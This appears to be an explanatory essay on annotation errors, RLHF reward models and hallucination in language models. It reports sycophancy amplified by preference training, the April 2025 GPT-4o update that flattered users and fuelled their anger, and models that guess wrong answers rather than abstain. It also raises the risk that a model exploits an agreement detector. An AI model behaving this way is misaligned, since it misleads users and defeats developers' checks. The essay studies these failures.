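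They then tested the model on questions by annotators whose work was not in the training set. In five such trials on OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size. A further experiment, using the most prolific annotators, tested whether some of them had just written harder questions. Moving 10% to 30% of an annotator's examples into the training set raised accuracy on that annotator's remaining questions by 10 to 20 points, which wouldn't happen if the questions were simply difficult. There was little of this effect in MultiNLI, a much larger dataset in which the most prolific annotators wrote a smaller share of the examples.

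An ordinary held-out test doesn't show whether a model has learned its annotators' habits, because a random split puts examples by the same annotators in both the training and test sets. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the test set. That exposes the habits of individual annotators, but not a habit they all share, such as writing "nobody" in contradictions.

Developers can check for errors that annotators share by hiding the premise. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two models scored 77% to 88% with the premise and 21% to 29% without it, below the 33% expected from random guessing. This is encouraging, though a model can also score that low by giving nearly the same answer every time the premise is missing. Training a classifier to look for clues in the hypotheses would be a tougher test.

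### Accurate records of the wrong quantity

Developers often use a number that someone has already recorded instead of asking annotators for labels. Such a proxy label can be accurate and still be wrong for the purpose. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that American health organisations used to find patients who needed extra help. The system predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more.

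The American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Among patients the algorithm rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

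*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a later study, points out that models predicted costs equally well for both groups, so the usual held-out test on costs would have missed the bias. More patients would not have helped either, since the manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own national data, which covered more than 3.5 million people.

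The researchers and the manufacturer reduced the bias by 86% on one measure by changing the label from cost to a combination of predicted cost and predicted health, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* (the trade publication HealthExec gives 84%). They could do this because the data also included patients' chronic conditions. Billing records alone don't show that cost is a poor measure of need.

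### Majority votes and minority views

The 40% calculation also applies to opinions. Suppose 30% of people find a certain kind of joke offensive. A majority vote of five annotators will mark such a joke as offensive 16% of the time, and a majority vote of 25 will do so less than 2% of the time. This corrects an error if the 30% are mistaken, but almost erases their view from the dataset if it is reasonable, and the vote count can't be used to tell which has happened.

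In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to 107 locally relevant questions. Each question had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers had majority support, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

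Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted the same share at random, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more majority-supported answers, close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore shows that people find many answers acceptable, but not that different communities accept different ones. Evidence of such differences between communities has to come from the reasons participants wrote down and from Prabhakaran and colleagues' 2021 finding, cited by Chua and colleagues, that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

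### From comparisons to a reward model

These shared errors matter more when developers train a model to please its annotators. This is roughly what happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a raw language model into a chatbot. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

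The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

(Here σ is a function, not a standard deviation.) Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Equivalently, the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other. Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

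In the next stage, the chatbot should score well without drifting too far from the original model, because extreme responses can exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore maximise the average reward minus a penalty for the distance between the new and old response probabilities. If this works perfectly, the new probability of each response is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

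where π₀ is the original probability, β sets how hard the training pushes for reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This formula can turn a mild preference into a near-certainty. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. Annotators choose the agreeing response 62% of the time, so its score is 0.5 higher. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 41% of the time, and with β = 4, it agrees 76% of the time. With β = 10, it agrees 98% of the time, even though annotators chose the correction 38% of the time.

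### When training increases sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreeing with users when they are wrong. Unusually for a fault in language models, it often gets worse during preference training, which is supposed to improve behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the conditions under which this happens.

Let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their first theorem gives the exact change in the rate of agreement after ideal training:

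change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

The covariance and the average E are both taken over the original model's responses. The trained model's rate of agreement is E[A·e^(βr)]/E[e^(βr)], and subtracting the original rate, E[A], gives Cov(A, e^(βr))/E[e^(βr)]. So training increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing responses have larger weights e^(βr), on average, than the others.

If p is the original rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and non-agreeing responses, the change also equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the original model almost always corrects the mistake, so such a model has some protection, at least if β is moderate.

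When optimisation is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the direction of the change depends on the mean reward gap. This gap is the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of corrections. If it is positive, weak optimisation makes the model more sycophantic.

Strong optimisation can reduce agreement even when agreeing responses score higher on average, because it favours the highest-scoring responses. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 5. Agreement has a much higher average score, and at β = 1 training increases it. At β = 2 the rare high-scoring corrections have so much weight that training reduces agreement. Strong optimisation can also increase agreement when the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

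### Tracing the gap back to annotators

The mean reward gap has to come from somewhere, and with a learned reward it comes from people's choices. Comparing two agreeing responses says nothing about whether agreement is better than correction, and neither does comparing two corrections. Only mixed pairs, with one of each, can create a gap. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a mixed-pair bias statistic:

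B = average over mixed pairs of log[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing response. If people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, B is exactly equal to the mean reward gap.

B is an average of log-odds, so a few overwhelming rejections can outweigh many mild preferences, and B can differ in direction from a simple count of wins. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine tenths of the mixed pairs, and 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where it is dangerously wrong. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

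Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. When they don't, B still predicts the direction of the gap if B is large compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs, but it may not if B is small. The paper gives an example with four responses in which B is about 0.32 and the gap is slightly negative.

More data would not change this. The analysis already assumes that the reward model can represent any scores and has learned people's exact choice probabilities, as it could from an unlimited number of comparisons. The gap remains because it correctly summarizes what annotators prefer. A hundred comparisons might estimate a 62% preference to within about 5 percentage points, and a million to within 0.05 points, but both estimates lead to a reward for agreeing.

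Balancing the topics doesn't remove the gap either. Annotators may prefer a response that endorses a left-wing user's claim and also one that endorses a right-wing user's opposite claim. A dataset with equal numbers of each would look politically neutral, but both halves would train the reward model to reward agreement with the user.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may prefer agreement because a supportive answer feels better, or because they share the user's misconception. Based on the second explanation, they conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who writes the prompt also rates the responses. They have not tested this, but a developer could do so fairly easily by having a second person rate the responses to each prompt.

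### What the reward models favoured

To see how common the gap is, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistake. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, after asking whether muscle can turn into fat, the user adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges a correct answer by asking whether the model is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

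On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On most prompts the truthful responses scored higher on average, so an average over all prompts might hide the problem.

They then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation, using best-of-N, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, the selected response agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the gap was positive and less often on prompts where it was negative. The model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

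Selecting by a reward model produces what the reward model prefers, which isn't very surprising. But the gaps predicted the direction of change even though they came from responses that a different model wrote under explicit instructions, so they seem to measure something fairly general. The 30–40% figure deserves more caution, because part of the gap could be a preference for style. Responses written to support a user may be warmer or more confident than corrections, and the experiment didn't control for length or tone. Companies also use larger reward models than these, trained on data they don't publish.

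### A penalty for agreement

If the reward is biased towards agreement, an obvious response is to subtract something for agreeing. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest subtraction that works. For prompts with a false belief, the corrected reward is r − λA, with

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}

In the earlier example, where agreement had a lead of 0.5, λ is also 0.5 and the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as it did at the start. Of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the original, this one is closest to the model that ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training. This method doesn't reduce the sycophancy that the model had before training.

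The calculation gives a separate λ for each prompt, which would be impractical, so a developer would use one value for all prompts. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is a bigger difficulty. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can endorse a belief through what it includes and omits. Any real detector will make mistakes, and training against it rewards the model for exploiting them, for example by agreeing in words that the detector classifies as neutral.

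The penalty should also apply only when the user is wrong, since otherwise it would discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right. Applying it therefore requires knowing which beliefs are false. This is manageable for trivia questions with an answer key, but much harder when a user describes a quarrel with a friend and asks who was at fault. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

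### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, apparently because of a change in reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

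Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before and was researching related issues, but its release checks did not include a test for it. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

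The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

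The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same evidence as the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between responses, and how much they used the model. If people like being agreed with, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test that measures it. The pharmacy's test had the same flaw when the same annotators labelled the training and test scans.

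OpenAI's explanation fits the theory well, but it is not experimental evidence. The company called it an early assessment. It had released several changes together and has not shown what effect the thumbs-up signal would have had alone.

### Ratings without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that, apart from any bias, annotators often have no stable preference to measure. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the same person may answer quite differently a few months later. People also construct opinions on the spot, so the wording of a question affects the answer.

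Researchers found inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a standard friendly reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for essentially the same thing. On pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

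Some of this inconsistency is not a problem for training. If someone prefers response A three times out of four, the Bradley–Terry model can treat that as a weak preference, and purely random ratings cancel out given enough data. Inconsistency does lasting damage only if it is biased in one direction, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that it is. They found that annotators who were more consistent than the median rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the others did. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests.

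This is the most important result in the paper, but it is hard to interpret. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link may come from the scale itself. It also isn't clear that filtering improves the verdicts, and the researchers say they don't know whether it would improve a reward model. They found no personal characteristics that would let a developer screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

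Inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they also appeared among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and the type of content. Existing statistical models with separate parameters for each annotator and item could probably account for much of the inconsistency, but they can't recover an opinion about "Hello" that the annotator never had.

The cheapest useful step for developers is to show some annotators the same item twice. Many preference datasets contain no repeats, so nobody can check how consistently each annotator rates. Repeats will not catch every problem, because an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will give consistent ratings that don't measure what the developer intended.

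### Raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that distress among raters is another source of shared error. Some raters spend long hours reading about violence, abuse and self-harm, with low pay and little support. A distressed rater might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If many raters work under such conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

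In their simple model, a fraction f of the ratings come from people under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting response by δ, so the overall preference shifts by fδ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47, which adds about 0.12 to the reward difference. At β = 10, this would more than triple the odds of the comforting response, so a model that would otherwise give the two responses equally often would give the comforting one about 77% of the time.

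The arithmetic is right, but the values of f and δ are invented for illustration. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that strain changes how people compare chatbot responses. The paper presents the idea as a hypothesis with five predictions. One is that raters favour validation more strongly the more disturbing material they have seen, which only companies that hold the raters' records could test. Outsiders could check whether models are especially validating on prompts about distress and loneliness, but a company might also have made its model behave that way on purpose.

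### Written principles, checkable rewards and AI feedback

Given these problems with human comparisons, perhaps developers should rely on them less, for example by writing down what a model must not do. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that judging "which response is better?" combines accuracy, tone, length and many other qualities in proportions that vary with the situation, so no amount of data can settle the question. A prohibition such as "do not fabricate citations" is easier to check, and each new one narrows the range of acceptable responses. Cheng cites methods that perform well while learning only from bad examples, as well as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own responses according to written principles.

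The paper contains no new experiments, and its distinction seems too sharp. Whether a response fabricates citations is a matter of fact, but whether it is "harmful" depends on context, much as whether it is "better" does. A model could also obey every prohibition by refusing to answer, and Cheng accepts that helpfulness and tone may still need positive preferences. The natural rule against sycophancy would be "do not endorse false beliefs", but applying it, like applying the agreement penalty, requires knowing which beliefs are false.

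Another option is to reward only what a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a proof is valid. An annotator's wish for agreement can't affect such a reward. If it still favours bad responses, Shapira and colleagues would call this a fault in the specification, which developers can find and repair. They do need to check for faults, because answer keys contain errors, as the audits of *Humanity's Last Exam* showed. Much of what people ask chatbots about also can't be checked this way. No program can verify whether advice about a divorce was kind and sensible, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that human preferences remain central to safety training and personalisation.

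The third option is to have AI models make the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this kind of feedback, because a model following explicit rules need not share annotators' preference for answers that agree with them. But these models learned from human text, and often from human ratings, so they may have inherited some of the same biases.

AI judges may also share biases. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the hidden-premise test on sentences written by three language models instead of paid workers. Classifiers could again guess the labels from the hypotheses alone. Those trained on one model's sentences did much better on the other models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that the models had similar writing habits. The models in that study are now old, and it tested how they write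 sentences rather than how they judge responses. Still, a developer who replaces five annotators with five AI judges should measure how often the judges make the same mistakes.

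## What more data improves, and the rare facts it leaves uncertain

More data reduces the pharmacy's 2% measured error. Such reductions are often regular enough for developers to forecast before they pay for the data, which is the best argument for larger datasets. But more scans typed by the same people would not correct the pharmacy's misread abbreviation, and more comparisons from the same kind of annotators would not eliminate a chatbot's sycophancy.

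### Scaling laws

Language models are the best-studied case. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Its loss on a token is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. As developers train models on more and more text, the average loss on new text usually stays close to a simple curve, called a scaling law:

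L(n) = E + B·n^(−β)

Here n is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, mostly because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. The second term is the part of the loss that more data can reduce. B sets its size, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as n grows.

Halving the reducible part of the loss takes 2^(1/β) times as much data, or about ten times as much if β = 0.3. Suppose the irreducible loss E is 1.7 and the reducible part is 0.2 after a trillion tokens, for a total loss of 1.9. Ten trillion tokens would lower the loss to 1.8, and a hundred trillion would lower it to 1.75. Each tenfold increase in data reduces the loss by half as much as the previous one.

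These values are realistic. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a similar curve, with an extra term for model size, and estimated β at 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it in 2024 and got about 0.37. Halving the reducible part of the loss would take 12 times the data on the first estimate and 6 or 7 times on the second. Long-range forecasts therefore depend a good deal on the fit. Still, OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss quite accurately from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

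We can learn little about particular errors from a forecast of the average loss, because each error contributes so little to the average. Suppose one token in a million is the dose of a rare drug, and the model gives the right dose a probability of 1%. The loss on that token is 4.6. Learning the dose perfectly would lower the average loss by 0.0000046, which is too little to notice on a loss curve.

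Abilities can also change abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. If a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 0.5% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 61% of the time. Someone tracking only completed tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then rapid improvement. OpenAI's GPT-4 report described a task on which larger models had been doing worse, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

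### Estimating what a dataset lacks

Many of the errors that don't show up in the average are in the long tail, the many kinds of case that are each rare but together common. A few hundred products might account for most of the pharmacy's prescriptions, while thousands of others are prescribed only occasionally. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how much of the tail a dataset lacks, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

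If N₁ products appear exactly once in a dataset of n scans, a scan picked at random has an N₁/n chance of showing a product that none of the other scans show. A new scan from the same source is in almost the same position as the picked one, so the chance that it shows a product missing from the dataset is also about N₁/n.

If product i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of products seen exactly once in n scans is Σ n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the next product is new after n − 1 scans. With 50,000 scans and 400 products seen once, the Good–Turing estimate of this chance is 400/50,000, or 0.8%. If a chain fills 10,000 prescriptions a day, about 80 of them would be for products missing from the training data.

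More data would include more examples of most of those 400 products. It would also add products missing from the first 50,000 scans, and many of these would appear only once. Kalai and Vempala (2024) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that when frequencies follow a power law, a constant fraction of the entities often appears exactly once, however large the dataset is. The table shows what happens if the number of products seen grows as n^0.7.

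| Scans | Products seen | Products seen exactly once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 570 | 400 | 0.8% |
| 500,000 | 2,900 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| 5,000,000 | 14,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% |

In every row, about 70% of the products seen are singletons. The chance of meeting a new product falls with more data, but halving it takes ten times as much, as in the scaling law with β = 0.3. This may not be a coincidence, since one explanation of scaling laws is that a model learns a huge number of separate things, each rather suddenly, and that the smooth curve is the total probability of those it hasn't learned yet.

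A pharmacy's catalogue is finite, so with enough scans every product would eventually be scanned more than once. More data doesn't eliminate facts about people and events that appear only once in the same way, because new ones keep arising.

### Generating facts and recognising them

A pharmacy's software could flag a product it has never seen, but language models often produce a plausible falsehood, called a hallucination, when they lack a fact. In May 2025, researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

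Kalai and Vempala look for a cause of such errors other than flawed data. They distinguish systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, from arbitrary ones, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn a rule for comparing any two numbers, but no rule determines what someone ate. Hallucinations appear even in their idealised model of training, where the text contains no falsehoods, the world doesn't change, and each document states at most one fact.

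In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave a more general argument, based on the idea that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. They divided all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. (This E is unrelated to the E in the scaling law.) A language model gives each text a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

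1. Set up a classification test called "Is it valid?". Half of the examples are valid texts, each appearing in proportion to its frequency in the source of the training data. The other half are errors picked uniformly from E.
2. Use the language model as a classifier, by accepting a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise. Call the share of mistakes err_iiv.
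3. Consider the errors that the classifier accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. These mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to err as they do to err_iiv.
4. Consider the valid texts that the classifier rejects. If they make up a share s of the real text, they make up s/2 of the test. A calibrated model gives all the rejected texts together a probability close to s, within some margin δ. Hardly any of this can go to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. At least s − |V|/|E| − δ must go to errors.

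Adding the two kinds of mistake gives

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The bound can be close to the actual error rate, as a small example shows. Suppose a model generates statements about the birthdays of 100 people, all equally often, and has memorised the 80 birthdays that were in its training data. For each of the other 20 people, it gives all 365 dates the same probability. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. Each statement about the 20 people has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the 20 true ones. Those 20 make up 10% of the test. Since δ is zero, err is at least 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

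The argument depends on calibration, which here means that the model's total probability for the accepted texts matches their real frequency. Ordinary training tends to produce this match. Kalai and colleagues show that the gap between the two, δ, equals the slope of the loss as the probabilities of the accepted texts are scaled up or down. If the slope weren't zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, and training would make that change.

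The requirement is weak, since even a model that gives every text the same probability meets it. But it stops a model from avoiding the 20 unknown people, because real text mentions their birthdays. A good predictor has to give those mentions some probability, and it can't determine which dates are right.

### From singletons to an error rate

The Good–Turing method estimates how often birthdays missing from a training set will come up, even though nobody can list them. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that, for arbitrary facts, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the singleton rate, which is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a base model, which has only learned to predict text, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text has no errors and includes many examples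 of people saying that they don't know.

The model may get every singleton right. Singletons matter because their number indicates how many other facts are missing from the data.

The 20% is also a share of mentions. Suppose 1,000 mentions of birthdays cover 300 people, and 200 of those people are mentioned only once. The singleton rate is then 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, although two thirds of the people are singletons. The resulting error rate applies when users ask about each person in proportion to how often the training data mentions them. It is likely to be higher for users who ask mostly about obscure people.

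The formal guarantee is weaker than the rule of thumb. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, a theorem in the 2025 paper states that, with 99% probability,

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 19% for a billion examples, but only about 8% for a million. The proof uses cautious approximations, so the true rate is probably near 20% in both cases. The paper also proves that some calibrated model can have an error rate as low as about the singleton rate, so no theorem of this kind could guarantee a much higher minimum.

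### Ways around the bound

Kalai and Vempala explicitly deny that hallucination is inevitable, though the title of their paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, has led some people to think it is. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text very badly, which the theorem allows.

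A useful model could similarly abstain when it's unsure. This makes it miscalibrated as a predictor of text, because real documents seldom admit that the writer doesn't know a date. Later stages of training already push models toward miscalibration. OpenAI found that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and that the version after reinforcement learning was less so. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

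Letting a model look things up helps because a search engine can find a fact that appears on only one page, while the model may need to see a fact many times in training to learn it reliably. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a database containing only the training text can help, since a model may not retain everything it has read. Neither a search engine nor such a database can supply a birthday that nobody has published. When a search fails, the model may still guess if its developers have rewarded it for guessing.

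The bound doesn't explain every hallucination either. Authors advertise their work, so most books and articles appear many times in the training data, and the theorem gives no reason to expect invented references. Yet models have been notorious for them, and some American lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine after submitting cases a chatbot had made up. Limited capacity to store so many titles may be the cause. Other errors come from the way a model processes text, not from a lack of data. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

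Under some of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, an error term in their bound grows with the size of the corpus until the bound guarantees nothing, which leaves open whether enough data would eliminate hallucinations. *Innovation* (2026), by Das and Srivastava, proves that in its framework, any model that generates statements absent from its training data will produce false ones at a comparable rate, however large the corpus is, and only a model that never goes beyond its data avoids this.

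The result is convincing for birthdays, but it doesn't apply to addition, because a model that has learned to add can generate any number of new sums and get them all right. It applies only where true and false statements look alike to the model, so how much it explains depends on how often that happens.

### Testing the singleton prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough to control fully. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of facts that appeared exactly once by changing how often facts were repeated. As this share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%.

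The hallucination rate rose only half as fast as the share of singletons. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. But a count of singletons doesn't reliably predict the hallucination rate, since Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied a lot with the model and the data.

They then fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. They also deliberately miscalibrated a model by repeating a few training examples many times. This shifts probability towards facts the model has learned well and away from uncertain ones, where it tends to hallucinate. In T5, a small model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although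 it would have kept improving under ordinary training.

The 40% figure has attracted attention because developers normally remove duplicates from their data. It may not carry over to current chatbots, most of which are decoder-only models like GPT-2. In GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucinations, and repetition at the start of training reduced them by only 8% to 10%. This evidence does not justify abandoning deduplication, and Miao and Kearns warn that a model may start to bring up the repeated facts too often.

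### Discoveries and hallucinations

Removing rare facts from the training data would lower the singleton rate, but it might also make a model less useful. A true statement that nobody has written down is absent from the data, just as a falsehood is. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) use this similarity to apply the theory to scientific discovery in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*.

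Kalai and Vempala's proof treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so a model would almost never make a discovery, because far more of those statements are false than true. In science, however, existing knowledge makes some untested ideas more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of plausible candidates. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will make one discovery per hallucination on average. At 10%, it will make one discovery for every nine hallucinations.

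The researchers trained two open models, with 20 and 12 billion parameters, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The training data came from a November 2024 snapshot of a public database. The test materials first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. A singleton was a combination of elements, such as iron and oxygen, that occurred in only one training example. The researchers varied the share of singletons from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of examples fixed.

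More singletons led to more discoveries with both models, and also in a second task on editing DNA sequences. When one of the models was tested on held-out materials from the 2024 snapshot, more singletons also led to more hallucinations. Discoveries still increased when every training set covered the same 5,000 combinations of elements, so a greater variety of combinations alone doesn't explain the gain.

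Training on the same data three or five times instead of once removed the effect, apparently because it made the models less well calibrated when there were many singletons. This agrees with Miao and Kearns's finding that repetition changes how a model handles rare facts, though here repetition led to fewer discoveries at high singleton rates.

In these experiments, a proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched the recorded material or edit, so a different formula that would have worked just as well counted as a failure. The results still suggest that a developer who wants new ideas from a model should focus less on preventing every false proposal and more on checking what the model proposes.

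### Error rates in recent models

Chatbots go through much more training after the base stage, so the singleton bound doesn't apply to them directly. They could abstain, but they often guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the way developers score chatbots. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, and developers choose the models and training methods that score well.

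The paper tested four models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. It reports accuracy and a score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and the difference between the two is the error rate. The paper also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. The table gives the results in per cent, rounded to within about a point.

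| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

GPT-5 scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on accuracy, but it also gave far more wrong answers. The main difference was that Claude declined a third of the questions. When they answered, GPT-5 was wrong 47% of the time and Claude 45%.

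The safeguard cut wrong answers by a third to two thirds, so the models evidently contained some unused information about their own uncertainty. It also lowered all four accuracy scores, which gives developers who compete on accuracy a reason not to adopt it.

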